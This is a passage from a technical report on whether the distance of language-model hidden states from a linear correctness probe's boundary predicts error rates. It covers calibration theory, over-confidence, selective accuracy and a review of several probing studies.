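Cho and colleagues' results suggest that right and wrong answers in language models are often close to the favorable case, at least when the researchers supply the answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and reduced each hidden state to eight numbers with partial least squares, which finds the directions most closely related to the labels. They then compared a logistic regression probe with a simpler classifier that uses only a state's distances to the two class averages. In nine models, the AUROCs of the two methods were within 0.02 of each other. For Qwen2-7B, the probe scored 0.885 and the simpler classifier scored 0.891.

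More flexible classifiers mostly did no better than the linear probe, which suggests that right and wrong answers don't differ greatly in spread or shape. A support vector machine with curved boundaries scored 0.004 to 0.024 below the probe in every model. In a separate comparison on Qwen2-7B, a classifier that fits a covariance matrix for each class, and so can represent the quadratic log-odds above, scored 0.921 against the probe's 0.910. That gain is well within the noise, since the scores had a standard deviation of nearly 0.04 across test sets. Describing each class with two or three averages instead of one lowered the AUROC to 0.886 and 0.897, which suggests that each class forms a single cluster.

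The pattern also appears without the eight-dimensional subspace. With all the original dimensions, distances to the class averages still gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91, and the subspace added 0.057 on average. In the paper's table, a method based on the convex hull of each class was up to 0.05 worse than the probe, so the paper slightly overstates the agreement when it says that every geometric method came within 0.02.

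These results support ranking answers by a linear score, but they do not show that the scores are calibrated, because AUROC depends only on their order. They are also weak evidence about the answers farthest from the boundary. AUROC compares all pairs of right and wrong answers, and only a few of these pairs include an answer in the far tail, where unequal spread distorts the ranking most. A classifier could fail badly on the farthest 2% of answers and lose very little AUROC, but those are the answers a researcher would rely on when selecting by distance.

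The score from class averages also differs slightly from distance to a hyperplane. Cho and colleagues' score depends on ||x − μ₀|| − ||x − μ₁||, the difference between the distances from state x to the two averages. This equals the difference between the squared distances, which is linear in x, divided by the sum of the distances. Both scores have the same boundary, but at a given distance from it, theirs is smaller in magnitude for states farther from both averages, so the two can rank answers differently.

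The larger limitation is that the model didn't write the answers. Cho and colleagues measured the difference on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset where they could grade the model's answers exactly. For Qwen2-7B, class averages reached an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on the model's own. Part of this drop is probably because the model's own errors are harder to detect, since a supplied wrong answer may be one that the model would never have chosen. The model's own right and wrong answers must overlap much more than the supplied ones, and the two groups may not have the same simple shape.

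### Why the training loss matters

A probe's weights minimise a loss, and different losses lead to different scores even with unlimited data. To compare them, Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, consider an input that has probability η of belonging to the positive class, and look for the score t that minimises the expected loss

ηφ(t) + (1 − η)φ(−t),

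where φ is the loss for a positive example, and a negative example with score t has loss φ(−t). The logistic loss is φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)). Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives 1/(1 + e^(−t)) = η, and therefore t = log(η/(1 − η)). The ideal score is the log-odds. An answer with a 60% chance of being right should score 0.41, and one with a 99% chance should score 4.60.

Support vector machines usually use the hinge loss, φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t). For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss is 1 + (1 − 2η)t, a straight line whose lowest point is at one end. Going past either end only adds to the loss, so the ideal score is 1 if η is above one half and −1 if it is below. Answers with a 60% chance and a 99% chance of being right therefore have the same ideal score. Bartlett and Tewari conclude that the hinge-loss score can't be used to estimate probabilities in any interval.

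Squaring the hinge loss makes it possible to recover the probability η, because the ideal score becomes 2η − 1. A loss that is one-third squared hinge and two-thirds ordinary hinge allows recovery only of probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. With the ordinary hinge loss, many training examples have no effect on the final classifier, which makes kernel versions faster to run. Bartlett and Tewari prove that this advantage disappears for examples whose probabilities lie in the range that the loss can recover.

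Their results apply to classifiers flexible enough to give any score to any input. A linear probe can't score 1 everywhere on one side of its boundary and −1 everywhere on the other, so its score still varies with distance even when it is trained with the hinge loss. In the equal-covariance Gaussian case, that score ranks answers correctly as long as w points in roughly the right direction, and Platt scaling can then fit the slope needed to turn the score into a probability. But the hinge loss, unlike the logistic loss, gives no reason for the size of the score to track the chance of being right, so any such relationship has to come from the data.

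### Over-confidence when the probe has many weights

The ideal scores above assume unlimited data, but a probe with 4,096 weights might be trained on only 10,000 answers, or about 2.4 answers per weight.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression without a penalty on large weights is over-confident even when its assumptions are exactly true. They assume Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model, and let the numbers of weights and examples grow while the ratio of weights to examples stays fixed and small. Whenever the fitted probability is above 0.5, it is higher than the true frequency. The gap is roughly proportional to the ratio of weights to examples, so it shrinks with more data.

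The effect is substantial at larger ratios. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) reports a simulation with 800 weights and 4,000 examples, in which the true logits had a variance of 5. The fitted weights were centered on about 1.5 times their true values. With half as many weights per example, the factor was 1.17. The fitted weight vector also pointed in the wrong direction, at an angle of about 32 degrees to the true one in the first case, as calculated from the paper's figures.

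The two errors compound. Suppose this probe gives a new answer a logit of 3, which is a probability of 0.95. The true logits of such answers average only 1.43, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, so their true probabilities average about 0.76.

The probe with 4,096 weights and 10,000 answers has a ratio of 0.41. At that ratio, logistic regression may have no finite solution, because a hyperplane may separate the training set perfectly. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when this happens for Gaussian inputs of any covariance. If the labels are random and evenly split, a large training set is almost certainly separable once the ratio exceeds 1/2. If the labels depend on the inputs, separation is easier and the threshold is lower. For a ratio of 0.41 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their formula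 implies that separation becomes almost certain once the standard deviation of the true logits exceeds about 1.3. At that signal strength, even a perfect probe would classify only about 71% of new answers correctly.

If the signal is any stronger than that, a hyperplane will almost certainly classify all 10,000 training answers correctly, even though no hyperplane could classify all new answers correctly. Without a penalty, the fitted probabilities then all approach 0 or 1. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, so the exact threshold may differ, but a probe of this size can clearly produce raw probabilities that are far too extreme.

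Most researchers use a penalty. Bai and colleagues note that a penalty generally reduces calibration error if it shortens w without turning w too far from the true direction. They add that the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best one for calibration. A penalty that is too strong can make a probe under-confident by pulling every probability towards the average.

Using fewer dimensions also helps. When Cho and colleagues varied the size of their subspace, GPT-2's AUROC on TruthfulQA peaked at 0.758 with three dimensions and fell to 0.621 with 32. The largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-14B, fell only about 0.01 from its peak, so the drop from adding dimensions depends on the model.

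Over-confidence of this kind doesn't reverse the ranking of new answers. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, show how to correct it in the Gaussian setting. Their method scales the logits down according to the angle between the fitted and true weights, adds random noise that is larger for larger angles, and averages the resulting probabilities. As long as the angle is less than 90 degrees, the corrected probability still rises with distance, but more slowly than the probe's own probability. Li and Sur can estimate the angle from the data without knowing the true weights. They also prove that Platt scaling approaches the same correction as the held-out set grows, if the labels follow a curve very similar to the logistic one.

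### Why training distances are misleading

A far more practical problem arises when a researcher looks at distances on the answers that trained the probe. Suppose the training loss is the sum of the logistic losses plus a penalty of (λ/2)||w||². At the minimum, the weights satisfy

w = (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of answer i (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and pᵢ is its fitted probability. The logit of training answer j therefore includes the term (yⱼ − pⱼ)||xⱼ||²/λ. This is positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong, so it pushes every training answer towards its own label's side. The logit of a new answer contains no such term. With thousands of dimensions, ||xⱼ||² can be much larger than the products between different answers, and this single term can then account for much of the distance.

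If the training data are perfectly separable, a probe with a weak enough penalty classifies every training answer correctly, whatever its distance from the boundary. The training answers therefore can't show whether a larger distance means fewer errors on new answers. In one test by Cho and colleagues, a probe on Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.998 on its training answers and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. Some of that drop may come from the rewording.

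Using held-out answers avoids the problem. If there are too few labels to set some aside, a researcher can divide the questions into five groups and score each group with a probe trained on the other four, so that no answer is scored by a probe trained on its label. The five probes' weight vectors differ in length, so it is best to standardise each probe's scores before combining them.

### When abstaining raises accuracy

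Many users don't need the error rate at each distance. They choose a threshold τ, ignore every verdict with an unsigned distance below it, and want to know the accuracy of the rest, which is the selective accuracy. This depends only on the distribution of the correctness margin, the quantity that is positive for right verdicts and negative for wrong ones. Right verdicts that pass the threshold have margins of at least τ, and wrong ones have margins of −τ or less. If F(m) is the share of margins at or below m, the selective accuracy is

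A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, give conditions under which this accuracy moves in only one direction. Their measure of confidence for a two-class model is half the absolute log-odds of its prediction. For a logistic regression probe, this ranks verdicts in the same order as unsigned distance. Their Proposition 1 makes two assumptions about the margins:

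- The distribution is symmetric about its mean μ.
- It is left-log-concave, which means that log F(m) is concave for all m up to the mean.

Under these conditions, raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy if accuracy without abstention, A(0), is at least one half. If A(0) is below one half, raising the threshold never increases selective accuracy.

The proof is short for thresholds above the mean. By symmetry, 1 − F(τ) equals F(2μ − τ), so the log-odds that a remaining verdict is right are log F(2μ − τ) − log F(−τ). Both terms fall as τ increases. Because log F is increasing and concave, it is steeper further to the left. If μ is positive, the second term is evaluated further to the left than the first, so it falls faster and the difference grows. If μ is negative, the first term falls faster and the difference shrinks. Symmetry extends the argument to smaller thresholds.

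Gaussian margins meet both conditions. The table compares margins with means of 0.5 and −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Accuracy, mean 0.5 | Accuracy, mean −0.5 | Share of verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 7% |

At threshold 1 in the first case, 30.9% of all verdicts are right and kept and 6.7% are wrong and kept, so accuracy among the kept verdicts is 30.9/37.6, or 0.82. In the second case, 6.7% are right and kept and 30.9% are wrong and kept, so accuracy is 0.18. The threshold removes 78% of the errors and 55% of the right verdicts in the first case, but 55% of the errors and 78% of the right verdicts in the second.

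The balanced Gaussian example at the start of this section also fits the theorem. Signed distances are centered at 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong answers. Switching the sign for wrong answers centers both groups of margins at 1 with the same spread, so together they form a single Gaussian.

If the distribution of margins isn't symmetric, accuracy can rise and then fall as the threshold increases. Suppose 90% of margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10% are confident errors with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is 76% with no threshold and 79% at a threshold of 1, but it drops to 59% at 2 and 20% at 3, because these higher thresholds remove most of the ordinary verdicts and keep most of the confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that if accuracy was already rising, a certain kind of skew that lengthens the tail of right verdicts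 doesn't stop it from rising. They don't prove the same for skew towards wrong verdicts.

The other assumption, left-log-concavity, doesn't hold when the margins have heavy tails. For example, if the margins follow a Cauchy distribution centered at 0.5, accuracy is about 65% at thresholds of 0 and 1 but only 55% at a threshold of 5, even though the distribution is symmetric and its accuracy without abstention is well above one half.

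### Groups of questions that the probe gets wrong

The theorem applies separately to any group of questions with its own distribution of margins. Raising the threshold can therefore make a probe more accurate overall but less accurate on one group.

Suppose that margins are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 within each of two groups of questions. The mean is 1 in the first group, which contains 90% of the questions, and −0.5 in the second. The second group might be questions with a popular but false answer, which the probe tends to classify as correct. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 increases overall accuracy from 79% to 95% but lowers accuracy in the second group from 31% to 9%. That group then produces about 85% of the errors that pass the threshold. Such a group could arise because, as Lu found, correctness directions often follow a model's mistaken judgement of its own answer.

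Jones and colleagues observed similar patterns in five image and text datasets where a misleading feature often accompanied the label. They trained ordinary neural networks, not probes on language models, and divided each dataset into groups by label and misleading feature. Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five. The results for the least accurate group varied:

- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair color in photographs and gender was the misleading feature, accuracy in the worst group started below 50% and fell steadily.
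- On three other datasets, covering bird photographs, chest X-rays and toxic online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

CelebA fits Proposition 1 well. In two of the mixed datasets, the birds and the X-rays, the worst group was right more than half the time without abstention, but its margins were skewed towards confident errors, so the proposition didn't apply. In MultiNLI, one group benefited from abstention but still fell further behind the others. Jones and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid when two groups have log-concave margins of the same shape and differ only in their averages. The worse group then does at best as well as it would if the same total numbers of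 right and wrong predictions were spread over the groups at random.

They largely fixed the problem by training the models to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together, and abstention then helped the worst group on every dataset. A researcher could train a probe in the same way, but would first need to know which groups matter and label the training questions by group. Distance can't identify these groups, because a confident error is as far from the boundary as a confident success. To find them, the researcher has to check labelled answers separately by topic, question type or some other feature they have reason to suspect.

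## Do measured error rates in language models fall as distance grows?

Theory gives conditions under which accuracy rises with distance, but only measurements on held-out answers can show whether a particular probe meets them. Most researchers report how well a probe's score ranks answers, and some also report calibration. A few report the error rate at different distances, which is the most direct evidence.

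### Ten distance bins on TriviaQA

An and colleagues made the most direct check. They trained a logistic regression probe on 10,000 questions from the training set of TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, to predict whether a language model would answer correctly. They then sorted training questions into ten equal bins by unsigned distance from the probe's decision boundary and computed the probe's accuracy and F1 score in each. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's "known" labels that are right) and recall (the share of known questions that the probe labels "known"). Accuracy and F1 both rose from the nearest bin to the farthest. In the nearest bin, the AUROC was below 0.6.

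The steady rise in accuracy across the ten distance bins is good evidence only if the probe was not trained on the questions in those bins. An and colleagues set aside roughly 77,600 questions for fine-tuning, and their algorithm computes distances on those questions. If the bins contain them, each bin has about 7,800, which is enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. A steady rise across ten bins of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

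Even a perfectly calibrated probe would have a low AUROC in the nearest bin, because the bin covers such a narrow range of scores. The low AUROC there is therefore weaker evidence that samples near the boundary are noisy than An and colleagues take it to be. Suppose the logits in the bin are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. A calibrated probe then gives probabilities between 0.43 and 0.57, and its AUROC within the bin is only about 0.55. In the farthest bin, AUROC is biased upward, because the bin combines points far out on both sides of the boundary with none in between, and the probe can separate them easily. Accuracy is a better measure for comparing bins.

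Accuracy and F1 are also a problem because they depend on the mix of known and unknown questions in each bin. Llama 3 8B answers 66% of the TriviaQA training questions correctly, and Qwen3-8B answers 55%. If a model knows 90% of the questions in the farthest bin, a rule that labels every question "known" is 90% accurate there and has an F1 of 0.95. Reporting the share of the most common label next to each bin's accuracy would help.

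The main limitation is that unsigned bins measure errors in the probe's verdict. They say little about errors in the language model's answers, as these invented figures show:

| Bin | Side of the boundary | Questions | Model's answers right | Probe's verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | known | 500 | 55% | 55% |
| Nearest | unknown | 500 | 45% | 55% |
| Farthest | known | 500 | 95% | 95% |
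| Farthest | unknown | 500 | 10% | 90% |

The probe's accuracy rises from 55% in the bin nearest the boundary to 92.5% in the farthest. The language model's accuracy hardly changes, from 50% to 52.5%, because the farthest bin contains both the questions it almost always gets right and the ones it almost always gets wrong. Measuring how the model's error rate changes with distance requires a separate curve for each side of the boundary. The model's errors should become rarer with distance on the "known" side and more common on the "unknown" side.

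Separate curves would also show whether the probe is equally reliable on both sides. Far from the boundary, a probe could be right 98% of the time on the "known" side and only 60% of the time on the "unknown" side. If most of the distant questions were on the "known" side, the combined accuracy would still look high.

### A logistic probe on 10,705 graded answers

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, studied a system that acts on an answer if the answer's confidence score is high enough and otherwise sends it to a person. They used Gemma 2 2B, Google's open-weight language model with 2 billion parameters. Their probe was a logistic regression on the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt and answer, after rescaling each coordinate to unit variance. They trained it on 74,873 answers, about 32 per weight, so having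 too many weights should cause little over-confidence.

The test set had 10,705 answers, and 81% were correct. About 98% of the 10,705 came from SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a passage in the prompt. The results are therefore mostly about whether the model read a passage correctly, and less about what it remembers from training.

The probe's AUROC was 0.88. The average probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.80, and so did three classifiers given only the text of the passage, question and answer. Asking the same model to judge its answer in a separate prompt gave 0.72, and asking it to state a confidence along with the answer gave 0.57.

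With the cutoff at the boundary, where the probe's score is 0.5, the probe rejected 82.1% of the incorrect answers and accepted 76.1% of the correct ones. Its acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. Because 81% of all answers are correct, about 95% of the accepted answers are correct, but so are about 55% of the rejected ones.

The training loss explains most of this imbalance. Three-quarters of the training answers were correct, so Alves and Vermeersch gave each correct answer a third of the weight of an incorrect one, which divides the ideal odds by three. An answer with a 75% chance of being correct has true odds of 3 to 1, which the weights reduce to 1 to 1, so its ideal score is 0.5. The boundary therefore lies where about three-quarters of answers are correct. An answer just below it gets the verdict "incorrect" but is probably correct, so unsigned distance would badly mislead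 a researcher who used it to measure the reliability of such verdicts. Adding log 3, or about 1.1, to every logit would undo the weighting.

The same shift made the raw scores poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.22 over ten bins. The probe was under-confident, partly because of the weights and partly because the test questions accepted several reference answers while the training questions accepted only one. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.006. Alves and Vermeersch fitted the scaling on nine-tenths of the test answers at a time and applied it to the remaining tenth, so no answer affected its own probability. At this ECE, a sigmoid function of signed distance matched observed accuracy very closely on average.

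They also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. Giving every answer the same 81% probability scores about 0.16. The raw probe did no better, but it scored 0.09 after Platt scaling.

Alves and Vermeersch's results allow an estimate of error rates by distance, which they don't tabulate. For each of three accuracy targets, they found the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers met the target. The probe could accept 85.5% of answers at 90% accuracy, 62.1% at 95% and 38.2% at 97%. Subtracting the answers and errors in one group from those in the next gives the error rate in each band of scores. The table shows the results of this calculation for six question-answering datasets that the probe had not trained on, where the model answered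 65% of questions correctly.

| Band of scores | Share of answers, original datasets | Error rate | Share of answers, new datasets | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 97% threshold | 38% | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Between the 97% and 95% thresholds | 24% | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Between the 95% and 90% thresholds | 23% | 23% | 18% | 16% |
| Below the 90% threshold | 15% | over 70% | 61% | about 50% |

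The error rates would rise down the table for almost any score, because of how the thresholds are chosen. The number of answers in each band shows how useful the score is. A useless score would leave the top three rows nearly empty. This happened with the model's stated confidence, which couldn't reach even 90% accuracy at any threshold. Coverage on the original datasets hardly changed when the thresholds were chosen on nine-tenths of the answers and tested on the rest.

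These results also show why AUROC is a poor guide to the far tail. The text-only classifiers were only 0.08 behind the probe in AUROC, but too many of their highest-scoring answers were wrong, so at 95% accuracy they could accept 9% to 23% of answers, compared with 62% for the probe.

On the new datasets, the AUROC fell only to 0.83, but the share of answers the probe could accept at 95% accuracy fell to 21%. Part of the drop must come from the model's lower accuracy on these questions. With the original distance threshold of 0.5, accuracy among accepted answers was 88% instead of 95%, so the same threshold was less reliable on the new datasets.

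Alves and Vermeersch's probe did much worse on the 164 TruthfulQA answers, with an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70). Cho and colleagues got far better results on TruthfulQA with larger models, but they trained their probes on TruthfulQA itself and scored answers supplied by the dataset. Alves and Vermeersch trained theirs almost entirely on SQuAD and scored the model's own choices among common misconceptions. The sample is too small to show whether their probe is better or worse than its competitors, but the result gives no reason to expect the good SQuAD results to hold for questions of this type.

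### Probes against stated confidence in forecasting

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. The model reads a question and usually some news articles, reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability that it is right. The test set had 3,020 answers, ten for each of 302 questions.

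The probe and the model's stated probability ranked answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, its answers were right only 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, they were right 44% of the time. The probe's probabilities were close to the observed accuracy in all ten bins.

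For each token, this probe projects the hidden state onto two sets of 64 learned directions and multiplies each projection from the first set by each projection from the second. It averages each product over the tokens and feeds the resulting 4,096 averages to a linear classifier. The output is linear in these averages but quadratic in the hidden states, so it isn't the distance from one hidden state to a hyperplane. The result is therefore better evidence that activations contain usable information about confidence than that distance in the original space measures confidence.

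The comparison also favors the probe because it learned from thousands of labeled forecasts, while nobody recalibrated the stated probabilities on the same labels. When two scores rank answers equally well, a fitted curve can often make their calibration similar. Sarfati and colleagues also compared layers, reading positions and types of probe on the same 3,020 test answers and chose this type because it did best, which probably makes its figures slightly optimistic.

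Two of their other experiments come closer to distance as this report defines it. In the first, they averaged the hidden states of the question and reasoning at layer 28 of Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7-Flash and applied a linear probe. Because the probe is linear, its logit for the average state is the average of its logits for the individual tokens. On 2,960 forecasts, the probe's ECE was 0.054, against 0.287 for the model's stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.768, against 0.669. However, the reasoning often already contained a draft answer. On the 423 forecasts with no draft answer and a usable stated confidence, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.055, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.111. That interval includes zero, so the evidence that the probe ranks forecasts better is weaker than the evidence that it is better calibrated.

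The second experiment used a single hidden state, read just before the final answer to a mathematics problem. Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe on 3,999 problems and tested it on 580 answers to problems from the AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. The best alternatives, both based on token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.752 and an ECE of 0.270.

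They repeated the test on a copy of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state well-calibrated probabilities. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. But after isotonic regression, the model's stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143. This supports the suspicion that recalibration would remove some of the probe's calibration advantage in forecasting.

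### Logistic, difference-of-means and support vector probes

The choice of training loss might affect the quality of a linear probe's distances. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a small neural network with three linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B: logistic regression, difference of means, and a linear support vector machine (SVM). All four were trained on simple true and false statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", and then judged answers to questions.

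Bao and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and paired each question with its correct answer and one incorrect answer. In another test, they used TriviaQA and sampled 20 answers per question from the model itself. They measured AUROC, the Brier score, and ECE over ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

The SVM did best overall in both classification and calibration, but it was the only probe that received Platt scaling, which Bao and colleagues mention as one likely reason for its success. A fair comparison would give all four probes the same scaling on the same held-out statements. Until someone runs one, the result is better evidence for Platt scaling than for SVMs, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that the hinge loss gives no reason for the size of a score to track the chance of being right.

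They also found that ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. On two sets of questions about a passage in the prompt, adding solved examples raised the logistic probe's AUROC but worsened its calibration, which they attribute to over-confidence. Judged by AUROC alone, the probe's confidence would have seemed more trustworthy with the examples.

In a final test on TriviaQA, Bao and colleagues kept only the answers to which the SVM gave a probability above 0.5. This raised accuracy from 55.29% to 64.06% and kept 80.26% of the answers. These figures imply that about 20% of the rejected answers were right, and that the filter kept about 93% of the right answers and almost two-thirds of the wrong ones.

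In this test, the "false" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and the "true" verdicts only 64%, but in Alves and Vermeersch's study the positive verdicts were the reliable ones. Which side is more trustworthy depends heavily on the position of the boundary and the model's overall accuracy, so we can infer little about one side from a good result on the other. Bao and colleagues used a single threshold, so we also can't tell from their result whether accuracy would have kept rising at higher thresholds.

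### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report results for signed distance itself, which is unusual. They compute a difference-of-means score at the question's last token. This score is the signed distance from a hyperplane midway between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers.

The probe was trained on trivia questions and applied unchanged to five other sets of questions. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

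| Questions | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (held-out questions) | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Countries that cities are in | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

On most of these sets, the signed distance ranked questions better than the model's stated confidence did. One exception was simple arithmetic, where the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.913 and the distance scored 0.835.

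The scores were close to guessing on GSM8K, and adding more trivia questions to the training set didn't help. A probe trained on GSM8K itself did much better, so the hidden states do contain some relevant information that the direction learned from trivia doesn't capture. Sarfati and colleagues had more success with mathematics, but they trained on mathematics problems and read the hidden state after the model had reasoned through the problem, so their result doesn't contradict this one.

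Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions even though the prompt pushed them to answer in a fixed format. These questions consistently had the most negative signed distances, more negative than those of questions the same models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction can also be interpreted as a measure of confidence.

That interpretation is plausible, but part of the pattern comes from counting "I don't know" as a wrong answer. These replies were included in the average for wrong answers, which pulled the direction towards them. They also make the ranking task easier, because a question the model declines is probably easier to identify than one it gets wrong with confidence. The AUROC for attempted answers alone would be useful, since those are the errors that users need help detecting.

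The most extreme cases for Mistral 7B also fit the confidence interpretation. On questions about birth years, its highest-scoring right answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Its highest-scoring wrong answers were often off by only a few years, and one gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Near misses like this get the same label as wild guesses, so some of the confident errors may come from questions the model knew a good deal about.

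Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues show that signed distance can rank questions on several topics. They don't report accuracy by distance, so their results can't show that a given distance implies a low error rate.

### Distance at the model's output layer

A language model already contains a linear classifier, which is the output layer that chooses the next token. For a final hidden state z, each token v in the vocabulary has a logit w_v·z + b_v, and the model's preferred token is the one with the highest logit. The boundary between the preferred token c and another token k is the hyperplane where their logits are equal. The distance from z to that hyperplane is

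|(w_c − w_k)·z + (b_c − b_k)| / ||w_c − w_k||.

The numerator is the difference between the two logits. A small distance means a small change in z would give token k the higher logit.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, used this distance to detect wrong answers without labels or training. They had Llama 3.2 3B reason before answering CommonsenseQA questions. At each step, they averaged the distances to the boundaries with the most likely alternative tokens, then divided the average by the distance of z from an estimate of the average hidden state. They then averaged this ratio over all steps.

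Wrong answers tended to lie closer to the boundaries. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.692 with 1,000 alternatives per step and 0.686 with one, compared with 0.632 for the average log-probability of the tokens. Distance ranked answers somewhat better than token probabilities did, but still weakly.

Llama's output layer has no constants b_v, and for such models Liu and colleagues take the average hidden state to be the origin. Each normalised distance is then the cosine of the angle between z and w_c − w_k. Making z longer increases its distance from every boundary but doesn't change the score, so the experiment is evidence more about the direction of the hidden state than about its distance from a boundary.

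Unlike a correctness probe's boundary, these boundaries separate one token from another, so a large distance means that the model strongly favors one next token. It can do so while writing a false statement, and it can give similar probabilities to two wordings of a true one. That probably explains why the signal is so much weaker than that of the best trained probes.

### Do answer logits behave like evidence?

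*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter test for questions with two possible answers, A and B. The test uses the difference between the logits of the two answer tokens. Because these tokens are the same for every question, the difference is proportional to the signed distance of the final hidden state from one fixed hyperplane.

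The test comes from a theory of confidence in neuroscience, called statistical decision confidence. In the theory, a decision-maker receives noisy evidence d = Δ + ε, where Δ is the true strength of the stimulus and ε is random noise. The sign of d determines the choice. Confidence is the probability that the choice is correct given d, and it rises with the size of d. If the logit difference is a readout of such evidence, the theory makes four predictions:

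1. The model should choose A more often as the stimulus favors A more strongly.
2. The signed logit difference should rise with the strength of the stimulus in A's favor.
3. Among stimuli of equal strength, a larger absolute difference should mean a higher chance of being correct.
4. As the stimulus gets stronger, the absolute difference should rise for correct choices and fall for errors.

The fourth and least obvious prediction is that as the stimulus gets stronger, the average size of d rises for correct choices but falls for errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, increasing the stimulus strength from 0.5 to 2 raises the average from 1.01 to 2.06 for correct choices and lowers it from 0.64 to 0.37 for errors. An error on a strong stimulus requires enough noise to push d across zero, and noise that large rarely pushes it much further. A plot of the two averages against strength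 forms part of an X, so the pattern is called a folded X.

Kumaran and colleagues tested the predictions with images whose difficulty they controlled exactly. The models compared the contrast of two patches, compared the sizes of two circles, and classified shapes as round or not. The models always give the same logits for the same image, so at each difficulty level the researchers made many images that differed only in irrelevant details. This variation took the place of the noise ε.

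Qwen 2.5 7B matched all four predictions on all three tasks. In the contrast task, stimulus strength alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the absolute logit difference alone with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. At a fixed difficulty, the model was correct more often when the difference was larger. The difference grew with stimulus strength for correct choices (slope 8.08) and shrank for errors (slope −1.11), a pattern called the folded X.

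The researchers also turned the absolute differences into probabilities by dividing them by a constant fitted on other images and applying a sigmoid. These probabilities were well calibrated on 2,000 held-out images per task.

However, the boundary was sometimes in the wrong place. In the size task, Qwen was biased against the lower circle, and would have chosen it as the larger one only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were the same size. A logit difference of zero therefore didn't correspond to equal evidence for the two answers, so a biased output layer can have the same problem as a probe with a badly placed constant.

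The pattern didn't extend to complex visual reasoning. A larger logit difference still predicted correct answers there, even after accounting for question difficulty, but not all of the signatures appeared. The strong results come from perceptual tasks and a memory-based decision task in which the researchers knew how much evidence each question contained. Trivia questions and news forecasts have no equally precise measure of difficulty, so the same test is hard to run on the probes researchers use there.

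### What would be a sufficient test?

The studies differ greatly in how much they reveal about error rates far from the boundary:

| Study | Score | Ranking | Calibration | Error by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Unsigned distance | Within bins | No | Ten bins, for the probe's verdict |
| Alves and Vermeersch | Logistic probe's score | Yes | Yes | Coverage at three accuracy targets |
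| Sarfati and colleagues | Scores from several types of probe | Yes | Yes | Ten bins of probability |
| Bao and colleagues | Scores from four types of probe | Yes | Yes | One threshold |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Signed distance | Yes | No | No |
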